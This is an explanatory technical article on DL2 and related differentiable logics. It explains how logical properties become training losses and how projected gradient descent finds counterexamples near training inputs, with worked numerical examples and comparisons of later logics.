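# Training neural networks on counterexamples found by projected gradient descent: DL2 and its successors

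## Why train a network on inputs outside its training data?

Training on counterexamples is a machine learning technique for making a neural network obey a rule that its designers can state in advance. Researchers call this rule a property or a constraint and write it φ. Each round of training searches near the training examples for an input on which the network breaks the rule, then updates the network to do better on that input. The search can miss violations, so finding none does not prove that the rule holds everywhere. In *DL2* (short for Deep Learning with Differentiable Logic), Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019) developed the technique for rules written in a general logical language.

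### Networks, losses and gradients

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, written together as θ. For example, a classifier for handwritten digits takes an image x of 28 by 28 pixels, represented as 784 numbers between 0 and 1, and outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit. MNIST, the standard collection of such images, includes the correct label y for each one.

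A loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on one labelled example. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.7 when the probability is 0.5, and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a list of slopes, one per weight, each showing how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Ordinary training computes this gradient on a batch of examples, moves every weight a small step against its slope, and repeats.

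We can also hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which has 784 components, one per pixel. A step in the direction that increases the loss turns the image into one that the network handles worse. Training on counterexamples alternates between the two gradients. An inner search changes the input while the weights are fixed, and an outer update then adjusts the weights on the input it found.

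### Properties that the data leave out

A digit stays the same digit when every pixel gets slightly lighter or darker. A classifier should give all these versions the same label, but the training set doesn't include all of them.

The second example is a controller, ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that began as a lookup table from sensor measurements to manoeuvres. The table takes more than 2 GB of memory, according to *Reluplex* (2017), so engineers trained networks to approximate it. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes 45 networks, each with 300 hidden neurons. Each takes five inputs (the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a sample rule for the system: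 if an intruder approaches from the right, turn hard left. To be checkable, a rule like this has to be written as bounds on the five inputs and an ordering of the outputs that must hold everywhere inside those bounds. The literature uses ten such properties for ACAS Xu, and *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) describes all ten as input bounds with linear conditions on the output. The properties also cover the points between the table's entries, where the network's behaviour is only a by-product of training on the entries.

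*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) starts from the premise that networks often fail to learn safety properties from data alone. Its test case is a drone controller.

A 2017 paper by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues illustrates why this happens with points of two classes that a straight line can separate. Each point is surrounded by a square, and every location inside the square must get the same class as its centre. The original line cuts through some of the squares, so a boundary that avoids them all has to bend. Training on the points alone doesn't require this bend, because the straight line already separates them.

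### "For all" and "for most"

The squares are a two-dimensional case of a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a distance ε of a given point x:

B(x; ε) = { z : ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε }

Two distances between images are common. The L∞ distance is the largest change in any single pixel, so the L∞ ball of radius ε is a cube with sides of length 2ε, in which each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and its ball is round. The two distances can differ greatly in 784 dimensions. Shifting every pixel by 0.3 gives an L∞ distance of 0.3 but an L2 distance of 0.3 × √784, or 8.4.

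A universally quantified property must hold for every input in a region: ∀z ∈ B(x; ε), φ(z), where ∀ means "for all". A single counterexample, a z in the ball for which φ is false, makes the statement false. Random testing can only support the much weaker claim that φ holds for most inputs in the ball. The L∞ cube around one MNIST image has more than 10^236 corners, which is too many to test exhaustively.

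*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed how far the two demands can diverge. One of the paper's MNIST networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, made no errors on its training images, even with random noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to the pixels. Changes chosen by optimisation reduced accuracy on the same images to zero, with an average distortion of 0.058, smaller than the noise. Such inputs are now called adversarial examples.

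*Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2024) tests the property that no output probability changes by more than 0.1 within an L∞ ball of radius 0.4 around an input. An MNIST classifier with ordinary training, 99.17% accurate on unaltered test images, satisfied this property at 79.41% of randomly drawn neighbours but at only 0.02% of neighbours chosen by a gradient search. Someone who tested only random neighbours would have thought the network fairly stable.

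### Properties checked only on the training data

A network can also be trained to satisfy a property using only the training examples, by adding a loss term that penalises violations on them. This takes little compute, and Fischer and colleagues say most earlier work on training with constraints did it. They tested such properties, which they call training set constraints, alongside what they call global constraints. Despite the name, global constraints cover only small neighbourhoods around dataset images. The table gives the share of cases in which their baseline networks, which were not trained on the property, satisfied it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

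| Property | On dataset images only | In neighbourhoods of dataset images |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 91.39% | 0.00% |
| Lipschitz condition (outputs change at most L times as much as inputs) | 5.00% | 0.00% |
| Class similarity (a car scores higher as a truck than as a dog) | 93.67% | 50.47% |

The first row appears to show the largest difference, but it is the hardest to interpret because the two formulas differ. On dataset images, robustness means that if two images are close together, their output distributions must be close too. Two randomly drawn photographs are presumably seldom close, so the property usually holds whatever the network outputs. The neighbourhood version requires the network to give the correct class a high probability at every point of the ball. Class similarity is a fairer comparison, since the condition on the outputs is essentially the same in both columns and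 only the inputs change. There the baseline goes from being right nearly always to about half the time.

DL2's penalty and its gradient are both zero wherever a property holds. If the property already holds on 94% of the training examples, the penalty adjusts the weights using only the remaining 6%. Those examples are whatever violations the dataset happens to contain, and they may not resemble the violations at nearby inputs outside it.

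Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) ran into this problem in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, which compares DL2 with several fuzzy logics, older systems in which truth is a number between 0 and 1. They left out neighbourhood properties. They anticipated part of the problem, citing the high baselines in the DL2 paper, and weakened their networks to leave room for improvement. They trained on only 10% of Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), 50% of CIFAR-10 and 90% of a German traffic-sign dataset, with wrong labels on a tenth of the examples. With DL2, satisfaction of a class-similarity property rose from 84.31% to 89.15% on Fashion-MNIST and from 48.65% to 52.21% on CIFAR-10. On the traffic signs, they tested a different property, that the network puts either nearly all or almost none of its probability on a group of related signs, and satisfaction rose from 49.97%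 to 77.25%.

In their 2024 paper, Flinkow and colleagues say the constraints had no major impact on learning in these experiments because the datasets did not necessarily contain enough counterexamples. The explanation is sound in principle, but the 2023 results only partly support it. On CIFAR-10 the baseline violated the property about half the time, so violations can hardly have been scarce, and the best fuzzy logic reached 90.74% constraint satisfaction on the same data. The 2023 paper suggested another possible cause of DL2's weak results, a badly chosen λ, which is the weight given to the constraint relative to ordinary accuracy. The follow-up both searched for counterexamples outside the dataset and replaced the hand-tuned λ with an automatic balancing method, so comparing the two papers cannot show how much each problem contributed.

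A network sometimes violates the desired condition on many of its training inputs. On Fashion-MNIST, DL2's baseline satisfied the Lipschitz condition in only 5.62% of cases, and training on dataset images alone raised this to 99.78%. The case for training on inputs outside the dataset is strongest when the network satisfies the condition on nearly all the training data but violates it on nearby inputs.

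### From adversarial examples to DL2

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried training on the adversarial examples they found. They searched for the smallest change r to an input x, measured in L2 distance, that made the network give x + r a chosen wrong label. They kept a pool of these examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed it into the training set. A small MNIST network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, against 1.6% with a standard penalty on large weights and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The improvement appeared only when they also generated adversarial examples for the hidden layers. Their goal was better accuracy on ordinary images, and they changed the network's behaviour near the training images to achieve it.

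The search was slow. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced it with a quick method that changes every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss, which made it practical to produce adversarial examples throughout training.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then turned the neighbourhood itself into the goal. They wrote the aim of training as a minimum over a maximum:

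min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of allowed changes, which in their experiments is an L∞ ball. The inner maximum is the worst loss in the neighbourhood of one example, and the outer minimization looks for weights that keep this loss low. An MNIST network with ordinary training scored 99.2% on clean images and 6.4% under the single-step attack from 2014 with ε = 0.3. Training against that attack did not make networks robust to a stronger search at large ε, because they overfitted to the narrow set of examples it produces. Mądry and colleagues therefore trained against projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. Their MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy against the strongest attack they ran. If the inner maximum were computed exactly, a low value would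 guarantee that no allowed change fools the network. PGD only approximates it, and they acknowledge that their experiments do not rule out isolated points with much higher loss.

All of this concerns one property, that small changes to an input should not change its label. *Adversarial Sets for Regularising Neural Link Predictors* (Minervini, Demeester and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to logical rules. A link predictor scores possible facts in a database, such as "a cat is a feline", and represents each entity as a vector. It can give high scores to "a cat is a feline" and "a feline is an animal" but a low one to "a cat is an animal", which breaks the rule that if A is a B and B is a C, then A is a C. The search adjusts three vectors to make the first two facts outscore the third by as much as possible, and training then reduces the gap. The vectors need not belong to any entity in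 the database. Earlier methods had checked such rules on randomly drawn entities, but Minervini and colleagues objected that random entities may already satisfy the rule and so lead to less effective updates. Flinkow and colleagues later made much the same complaint about their own work.

Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, worked with networks that judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. One of their five rules was that if one sentence contradicts a second, the second also contradicts the first. Because sentences do not vary continuously the way vectors do, Minervini and Riedel looked for violations by changing one word of a sentence, deleting a phrase from it or inserting a phrase from another sentence in the corpus. They used a language model to discard implausible results.

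DL2 takes the rule as an input instead of building it into the method. A user writes a formula by joining comparisons between numbers, such as two of the network's outputs, with "and", "or" and "not". The system turns the formula into a loss, searches for a counterexample with PGD and trains on what it finds. Fischer and colleagues describe earlier methods that trained on inputs outside the dataset as tied to a specific constraint (Mądry) or a type of network (Minervini and colleagues, 2017). This is fair, though Minervini's link-prediction method already accepted a whole family of if-then rules, so DL2 differs from it in degree. DL2's formulas also cover regression and arbitrary comparisons between outputs, but its neighbourhoods are still simple shapes such as norm balls and line segments.

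## How does DL2 turn a logical property into a loss?

A logical property is either true or false of a network's output, which provides no useful gradient for training. DL2 therefore translates a property φ into a constraint loss L(φ), which is zero when φ holds and positive when it fails. A set of rules for translating formulas into such losses is called a differentiable logic.

### The translation rules

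The smallest parts of a DL2 formula are terms. A term can be a constant, an output of the network, or anything computed from these, as long as it is differentiable almost everywhere with respect to both the input and the weights. For example, the image dataset CIFAR-100 has no class "people", but a user can define p(people) as the sum of the probabilities for baby, boy, girl, man and woman, and use it in a formula.

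With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", Fischer and colleagues define the loss for comparisons between terms s and t, and for combinations of formulas φ and ψ, like this:

| Formula | Constraint loss |
|---|---|
| s ≤ t | max(s − t, 0) |
| s ≠ t | ξ if s equals t, otherwise 0 |
| s = t | L(s ≤ t ∧ t ≤ s), which works out as the absolute difference between s and t |
| s < t | L(s ≤ t ∧ s ≠ t) |
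| φ ∧ ψ | L(φ) + L(ψ) |
| φ ∨ ψ | L(φ) · L(ψ) |

Here ξ is a positive constant. Its size makes little difference in practice because ξ adds a penalty only when the two terms are exactly equal, and it contributes no gradient when they differ.

The overview of logics in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* swaps the translations in the last two rows, making "and" a product and "or" a sum. This must be a misprint, because a product would give zero loss when only one part holds, and "and" requires both.

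Negation has no loss rule of its own. DL2 moves each "not" inwards until it reaches a comparison, and then swaps the comparison for its opposite:

- ¬(φ ∧ ψ) becomes ¬φ ∨ ¬ψ, and ¬(φ ∨ ψ) becomes ¬φ ∧ ¬ψ.
- ¬¬φ becomes φ.
- ¬(s ≤ t) becomes t < s, and ¬(s < t) becomes t ≤ s.
- ¬(s = t) becomes s ≠ t, and ¬(s ≠ t) becomes s = t.

An implication, "if φ then ψ", goes in as ¬φ ∨ ψ.

### Why the loss is zero exactly when the formula holds

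Fischer and colleagues prove their main theorem about the translation, that L(φ) = 0 if and only if φ holds, by induction on the structure of the formula.

Moving negations inwards doesn't change a formula's meaning, so DL2 only has to handle comparisons joined by ∧ and ∨. The loss of s ≤ t is max(s − t, 0), which is never negative and is zero exactly when s ≤ t. The loss of s ≠ t is zero exactly when s and t differ. DL2 builds the other two comparisons from these, writing s = t as s ≤ t ∧ t ≤ s, and s < t as s ≤ t ∧ s ≠ t.

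Suppose the theorem holds for φ and for ψ, and that neither loss can be negative. A sum of two non-negative numbers is zero only if both are zero, so L(φ) + L(ψ) is zero exactly when φ and ψ both hold. A product is zero exactly when at least one factor is zero, so L(φ) · L(ψ) is zero exactly when φ ∨ ψ holds. Sums and products of non-negative numbers are also non-negative, so the same step works for formulas of any size.

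In *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2024) used Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check that DL2 is sound, meaning that a formula is true if its loss is zero. Their version of DL2 covers formulas without negation. They also found errors in earlier pen-and-paper proofs about other logics.

Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) dispute how useful the theorem is for training. In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, they object that the loss is never exactly zero in practice, and that the theorem doesn't explain why lowering the loss should make a network satisfy the property better. The first objection seems overstated for inequalities, since at a single input max(s − t, 0) is exactly zero whenever s ≤ t. It applies much better to equalities, such as a rule that an image generator must preserve the total brightness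 of its input, because two computed numbers will rarely agree to the last digit. The second objection is harder to answer. The theorem implies that a network with any positive loss, even 0.01, breaks the rule, but it doesn't rank the positive values.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier receives a photograph of a car, and we require that "truck" score at least as high as "dog", and that either "car" or "truck" receive a probability of at least 0.6:

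φ = (dog ≤ truck) ∧ (0.6 ≤ car ∨ 0.6 ≤ truck)

At one input the network outputs car 0.4, truck 0.2 and dog 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 spread over other classes. Then

L(φ) = max(0.3 − 0.2, 0) + max(0.6 − 0.4, 0) · max(0.6 − 0.2, 0) = 0.1 + 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.18

The property fails, so its negation should have a loss of zero. Moving the "not" inwards gives

¬φ = (truck < dog) ∨ (car < 0.6 ∧ truck < 0.6)

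All three comparisons are true here, so L(¬φ) = 0 · (0 + 0) = 0.

For a second input, the network outputs car 0.7, truck 0.15 and dog 0.05. φ holds, so L(φ) = 0. For the negation, truck exceeds dog by 0.1 and car exceeds 0.6 by 0.1. Truck is below 0.6, as ¬φ requires, so that term is 0. This gives L(¬φ) = 0.1 · (0.1 + 0) = 0.01.

The second input shows why DL2 needs both losses. A search for counterexamples often starts at an input where the property holds, and L(φ) has no slope there. L(¬φ) is positive there, and it falls if the search narrows the gap between truck and dog or lowers the score for car. The inner search therefore minimises L(¬φ) by changing the input. Once the search finds a violation, L(φ) is positive, and the outer update lowers it by changing the weights.

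L(¬φ) can't be computed from the number L(φ) alone, because the loss of a true formula is zero whether it holds by a small or a large margin. With outputs of car 0.9, truck 0.08 and dog 0.01, L(φ) is again zero, but L(¬φ) is 0.07 · 0.3 = 0.021 instead of 0.01. DL2 therefore has to go back to the formula and translate its negation separately.

The loss also depends on how the user writes the formula. Distributing the "and" over the "or" in φ gives (dog ≤ truck ∧ 0.6 ≤ car) ∨ (dog ≤ truck ∧ 0.6 ≤ truck). This formula means the same as φ, but its loss at the first input is (0.1 + 0.2) · (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.15 instead of 0.18. By the theorem, the two losses are zero at the same inputs. Elsewhere their values and slopes can differ, so training may take a different path.

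### Why the shape of the loss matters

Fischer and colleagues illustrate the importance of slopes by comparing DL2 with probabilistic soft logic, an older system that gives statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The task is to find a point x = (x₀, x₁) that satisfies x = (1, 1), starting from (0.2, 0.2). Probabilistic soft logic translates the formula into

max(x₀ + x₁ − 1, 0)

At (0.2, 0.2), x₀ + x₁ − 1 is −0.6, so the expression is zero and stays zero after any small move. Its gradient is (0, 0), so gradient descent stops there without satisfying the formula. DL2's loss is |x₀ − 1| + |x₁ − 1|, which is 1.6 at the same point and has gradient (−1, −1). With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent reaches (1, 1) in eight steps.

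The DL2 paper calls the first expression a loss, but it equals 1 at the target and 0 at the start, so it is a degree of truth. The loss would be 1 minus that degree. The comparison still holds after this correction, because the gradient at (0.2, 0.2) is zero either way. The gradient is zero over half of the unit square.

DL2's loss has flat spots too. One of the paper's training rules requires p(people) to be either very small or very large: p < ε ∨ p > 1 − ε. Between the two thresholds the loss is (p − ε) · (1 − ε − p), and its slope is 1 − 2p. At p = 0.5 the slope is zero even though the rule is furthest from holding there, so a positive loss doesn't guarantee a usable gradient. This is much less serious than a loss that is flat over half the square, because any small disturbance moves p off the flat spot and descent then continues to the nearer threshold.

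DL2's loss also depends on scale because it measures only absolute differences, as Flinkow and colleagues point out in their 2024 comparison. The false statement 21 ≤ 20 has a loss of 1, and 21,000 ≤ 20,000 has a loss of 1,000, although one might want to treat them as equally wrong. When a formula adds up quantities in different units, the one with the larger numbers can dominate the gradient.

A user can sometimes get better gradients by rewriting the formula. For example, the rule that the largest entry of a list must be below b gives a gradient only for that entry. DL2's query system, which searches for inputs to a trained network, replaces this rule with "every entry is below b". The two rules are logically equivalent, but the second gives a gradient for every entry that is too large.

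### The other logics

Later experiments compare DL2 with three alternatives. In fuzzy logics, where 1 means true and 0 means false, "not" turns a into 1 − a. These logics differ mainly in how they compute "and". Gödel logic takes the smaller of the two values, product logic multiplies them, and Łukasiewicz logic uses the expression from the (1, 1) example. Yager logic generalises Łukasiewicz logic by adding an adjustable exponent.

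Fuzzy logics have no standard way to evaluate comparisons between arbitrary numbers, so researchers have added one, and the results are sometimes odd. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the false statement 5 ≤ 3 gets a truth value of 0.75 and its true negation gets only 0.25. DL2 rewrites the negation as 3 < 5, which has a loss of zero.

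Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for rules about quantities that change over time, such as a robot's position. It gives each rule a score that is positive when the rule holds with room to spare and negative when it fails. The traditional score for "and" is the smaller of the two parts. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, looked for a replacement that would give a learning system more guidance. When the smallest score m is negative, they compute, over all the parts ρᵢ,

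Σ m · e^(rᵢ) · e^(νrᵢ) / Σ e^(νrᵢ), with rᵢ = (ρᵢ − m)/m

This is an average weighted towards the smallest score, and the constant ν controls how strongly. If both parts of an "and" score −1, the "and" also scores −1. If one part improves to −0.5, the minimum stays at −1, but the weighted average rises to about −0.93 (with ν = 3, the value they used). Oddly, if that part improves further to +1, the average falls back to about −0.998.

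In their simulated task, where a robot had to keep visiting two regions, the new score led to success 20–25% faster than the minimum. Without initial guidance, however, only 60% of 25 runs with the new score found a feasible solution, compared with 84% with the minimum.

Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) is the most recent of the three. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, let the loss run from −∞ (entirely true) to +∞ (entirely false). "Not" changes the sign. The other two connectives are smooth versions of the maximum and minimum, with a "hardness" p:

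- a and b: (1/p) · log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))
- a or b: −(1/p) · log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb))

As p grows, "and" approaches the larger of a and b, and "or" approaches the smaller. With p = 1, a = 2 and b = 1, the slope of "and" is 0.73 with respect to a and 0.27 with respect to b, so training mostly corrects the part that fails by more but still corrects the other.

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues argue that a search needs a nonzero slope even at inputs that satisfy the property, and that DL2's slope is zero there. The slope of L(φ) is indeed zero at those inputs, which matters if the search maximises L(φ), as it does in their training objective. The 2019 method instead minimises L(¬φ), which usually has a nonzero slope there.

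QLL has a drawback too, because its theorem that a formula holds exactly when its value is at most zero applies only in the limit of infinite p. With p = 5, two parts that each hold narrowly, with values of −0.05, combine under "and" to about +0.09, which wrongly indicates a violation.

### What no "and" can do

Each of these logics has a different weakness, and there is a mathematical reason why none of them avoids all the problems. Consider three things one might want from "and":

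- **Idempotence:** "a and a" has the same value as a, so repeating a condition changes nothing.
- **Associativity:** grouping doesn't matter, so "(a and b) and c" equals "a and (b and c)".
- **Shadow-lifting:** when all parts have the same non-zero value, improving any one of them improves the whole. The name refers to the way the smallest part otherwise hides, or shadows, the others.

Varnai and Dimarogonas showed that no "and" can be associative, idempotent and shadow-lifting. Take the truth scores {1, 1, 1 + ε} and {1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε} for a small positive ε. Associativity lets us group the equal scores first, and idempotence merges them into one. Both sets reduce to {1, 1 + ε}, so they must have the same value. But one score rises from 1 to 1 + ε between the first set and the second, so shadow-lifting requires the second set to have a higher value when ε is small.

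The contradiction requires all three conditions. Flinkow and colleagues' 2024 paper states the result without idempotence, but DL2 is a counterexample to that version because it uses addition for conjunction, and addition is associative and responds to every part.

| Logic | "a and b" | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | shadow-lifting |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | idempotence, shadow-lifting |
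| Yager | max(1 − ((1 − a)^p + (1 − b)^p)^(1/p), 0) | idempotence (except in the limit of large p), shadow-lifting |
| Product | a · b | idempotence |
| STL (Varnai and Dimarogonas) | weighted average near the minimum | associativity |
| DL2 | a + b | idempotence |
| QLL | (1/p) · log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)) | idempotence |

DL2's "and" is not idempotent, so writing a condition twice doubles its loss. A related effect appears in ordinary rules such as "the correct class scores highest", which is an "and" of nine comparisons when there are ten classes. If all nine fail by 0.03, the loss is 0.27, more than the 0.2 from a single failure by 0.2. Whether the nine small failures should count as worse depends on the application.

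Shadow-lifting alone doesn't make a logic easy to train with. In product logic, the slope for one part of a conjunction equals the truth value of the other, so when both truth values are 0.1, both slopes are only 0.1, whereas DL2's slope for each part is always 1.

### "For all" lies outside the logic

The properties that motivate DL2 cover every input in a region, but its logic has no symbol for "for all". Its formulas are about particular numbers, such as the network's outputs at one input z, and L(φ) measures whether φ holds at that input.

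"For all" could be read as a very long "and", with one comparison or group of comparisons for each input. DL2 would translate this into a sum with infinitely many terms.

Fischer and colleagues instead handle "for all" with an inner search for the input z* in the region B that minimises L(¬φ). The outer update then reduces L(φ) at z*.

Ślusarz and colleagues criticise this arrangement for treating robustness only semi-formally, and their own language includes quantifiers.

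The theorem applies to both steps, but only to one input at a time. If L(¬φ) is zero at z*, then z* is a counterexample. If L(¬φ) were positive at every point of B, the property would hold throughout B, but a search computes the loss only at the points it visits.

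## How does projected gradient descent find a violating input?

DL2's inner search uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to change an input z near a training example x until the property fails at z.

### From a probability to a search

Fischer and colleagues derive the search from what they want training to achieve, which is that the property holds at every z for as large a share of the data as possible:

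maximise over θ: Pr over x ∼ D of [ φ(x, z, θ) holds for all z ∈ A ]

D is the distribution the data come from. A is the set that z ranges over, usually all lists of n numbers, and the requirement that z lie near x is part of φ for now. Both x and z can stand for more than one input. In the Lipschitz condition, for example, x is a pair of training images and z is a pair of points, one near each image, so on MNIST the search changes 1,568 numbers at once.

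Equivalently, we can minimise the probability that a counterexample exists. Let [¬φ] be 1 when z violates the property and 0 when it doesn't. The maximum of [¬φ] over A is 1 if there is a counterexample anywhere in A and 0 otherwise, so the average of this maximum over the data is the probability we want to minimise:

minimise over θ: average over x of [ max over z ∈ A of [¬φ(x, z, θ)] ]

This is the min-max form that Mądry and colleagues used, except that the inner problem is to find a z that violates the property instead of one that maximizes the loss on a label.

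Suppose that for each x and θ we could find a point z* in A where [¬φ] is as large as possible. The property would then hold throughout A exactly when it holds at z*, so "for all z" would reduce to a condition on a single input. Fischer and colleagues describe the result as a game between an adversary (the inner search), which finds z* for the current weights, and an optimiser (the outer update), which adjusts the weights for the current z*. Since z* depends on θ, the search must run again whenever the weights change.

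Since [¬φ] gives no useful gradient, DL2 replaces it with the constraint loss of the negated property:

z* = the z ∈ A that minimises L(¬φ)(x, z, θ)

By the theorem about DL2's losses, L(¬φ) is zero, its lowest possible value, exactly at the counterexamples, so an exact minimisation over A would return one if any exist. If A contains none, [¬φ] is 0 throughout A and it doesn't matter which z is returned. The replacement is therefore valid in principle. The search is unreliable because gradient descent on a neural network can stop at a point that is not the minimum.

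### Why the distance condition leaves the loss

Fischer and colleagues give an example in which the network's raw score for the correct class y, before its conversion to a probability, must stay above a threshold δ near x:

‖x − z‖∞ ≤ ε ⟹ score(z) > δ

The negation of "if A then B" is "A and not B", so the search would have to minimise

L(¬φ) = max(‖x − z‖∞ − ε, 0) + max(score(z) − δ, 0)

The distance term is zero inside the ball, and the score term is zero where the score is low enough. Fischer and colleagues say the sum of these terms is hard to minimise because the terms differ in size, so gradient methods greedily minimise one of them. They credit Carlini and Wagner with reporting this problem in 2017.

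Suppose that moving every pixel by 0.01 in the best direction lowers the score by 0.5. The same move adds at most 0.01 to the distance, so descent leaves the ball and continues until the score falls below δ, by which time the image may be far from x. The distance term controls the search only after that point. Its gradient involves just the pixel that has moved furthest, so it pulls the image back one pixel at a time, and the score term pushes the image out again as soon as the score rises above δ. Multiplying the distance term by a large constant doesn't solve the problem, because the search then mostly keeps the image in the ball and makes little progress on the score.

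On its own, however, the distance term is easy to minimise, since a formula gives the nearest point of the ball directly. DL2 therefore looks through the property for conditions that confine z to a convex set with a fast projection. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A closed convex set has exactly one nearest point to any given input.) The paper lists line segments and balls in the L1, L2 and L∞ distances. DL2 removes these conditions from ¬φ and calls the remaining formula ψ. With B as the convex set, the search becomes

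z* = the z ∈ B that minimises L(ψ)(x, z, θ)

In the example, ψ is score(z) ≤ δ. A loss of zero still means that z is a counterexample, because projection keeps every z inside B. From here on, φ stands for the condition on the outputs alone, so ψ is ¬φ.

### One step of the search

For an L∞ ball, the usual update is

z ← Π( z − α · sign(∇L(¬φ)(z)) )

The gradient ∇L(¬φ)(z) has one component for each coordinate of z. The sign function turns each component into +1, −1 or 0. The step size is α, and Π moves the updated point to the nearest point of B. A search that maximises a loss uses the same formula with a plus sign instead of a minus.

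Taking the sign of the gradient moves every coordinate with a nonzero slope by the same amount. This suits an L∞ ball, where each pixel can change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change. It also helps with DL2's translation of "or", which multiplies two losses. The slopes of the product shrink as the losses shrink, but the length of a signed step stays the same. For L2 balls, the usual choice is to divide the gradient by its length, which preserves its direction.

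The projections onto the common regions are short formulas:

| Region | Nearest allowed point to z |
|---|---|
| L∞ ball of radius ε around x | min(max(zᵢ, xᵢ − ε), xᵢ + ε) in each coordinate |
| L2 ball of radius ε around x | z if ‖z − x‖₂ ≤ ε, otherwise x + ε · (z − x) / ‖z − x‖₂ |
| Valid pixel range | min(max(zᵢ, 0), 1) in each coordinate |

Suppose x = (0.5, 0.2), ε = 0.3 and a step ends at z = (0.8, 0.6). The L∞ projection keeps the first coordinate, because it has moved by exactly 0.3, and reduces the second to 0.5. The L2 distance from x to z is 0.5, so the L2 projection multiplies the change (0.3, 0.4) by 0.3/0.5, which moves z to (0.68, 0.44).

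An image has to satisfy both the ball condition and the pixel range. This is simple for an L∞ ball because both conditions define boxes, and the overlap of two boxes is another box. Its lower bound in each coordinate is the larger of xᵢ − ε and 0, and its upper bound is the smaller of xᵢ + ε and 1. With ε = 0.3, a black pixel can only take values from 0 to 0.3. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* uses this overlap for its robustness property. Its software stores the lower and upper bounds alongside each training image, so projecting a whole batch takes a single operation.

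An L2 ball is less convenient because projecting onto the ball and then clipping to the pixel range gives an allowed image that may not be the nearest one. With x = (0, 0) and ε = 0.5, projection moves the point (1, −1) to about (0.35, −0.35) and clipping then moves it to (0.35, 0), although the nearest allowed point is (0.5, 0). As a result, the search may move more slowly along the edge of the allowed region than it should.

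### A worked example

Let the network be f(z) = 2z₁ − z₂ and let the property be f(z) ≥ 0.4 for every z in the L∞ ball of radius 0.3 around x = (0.5, 0.2). The ball is a square, with z₁ between 0.2 and 0.8 and z₂ between −0.1 and 0.5. The step size is 0.1. The inequality holds at x, since f(x) = 0.8.

The two losses are L(φ) = max(0.4 − f(z), 0) and L(¬φ) = max(f(z) − 0.4, 0). The loss for ¬φ also adds a penalty ξ when f(z) is exactly 0.4, but this doesn't affect this path.

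| Point z | f(z) | L(¬φ) | L(φ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| (0.2, 0.5) | −0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A search that minimises L(¬φ) starts at x, where the gradient is (2, −1) and its sign is (1, −1). It subtracts 0.1 from z₁ and adds 0.1 to z₂, which gives (0.4, 0.3), where the property still holds. The gradient is unchanged, so the next step leads to (0.3, 0.4), where f is 0.2 and the property fails. L(¬φ) and its gradient are now zero, so the search stops without reaching the worst violation, which is at the corner (0.2, 0.5), where f is −0.1.

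The step size determines how far past the threshold this search goes. With steps of 0.01 instead of 0.1, it stops after 14 steps at (0.36, 0.34), where f is 0.38. It then passes a shortfall of 0.02 to the weight update instead of 0.2.

A search that maximises L(φ) does the opposite. It never leaves x, because L(φ) is zero there and stays zero after any small move, so the gradient is (0, 0). From (0.3, 0.4), the search follows the gradient (−2, 1) to (0.2, 0.5), which raises L(φ) from 0.2 to 0.5. The next step would take it to (0.1, 0.6), but the projection returns it to the corner.

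A search could therefore use L(¬φ) to move to the edge of the violating region, then L(φ) to move from there towards the worst violation. Alternatively, it could maximise the difference L(φ) − L(¬φ), which in this example equals 0.4 − f(z) everywhere except at the threshold, and so has a slope on both sides. Quantitative Linear Logic gets a slope on both sides from a single formula.

### Which objective the papers state

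The 2019 DL2 paper minimises L(¬φ), whereas Flinkow and colleagues define the counterexample as the point in the ball that maximises the constraint loss, which for DL2 is L(φ). *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* also maximises the constraint loss, but extends the method from balls to hyper-rectangles, which have separate lower and upper bounds for each coordinate.

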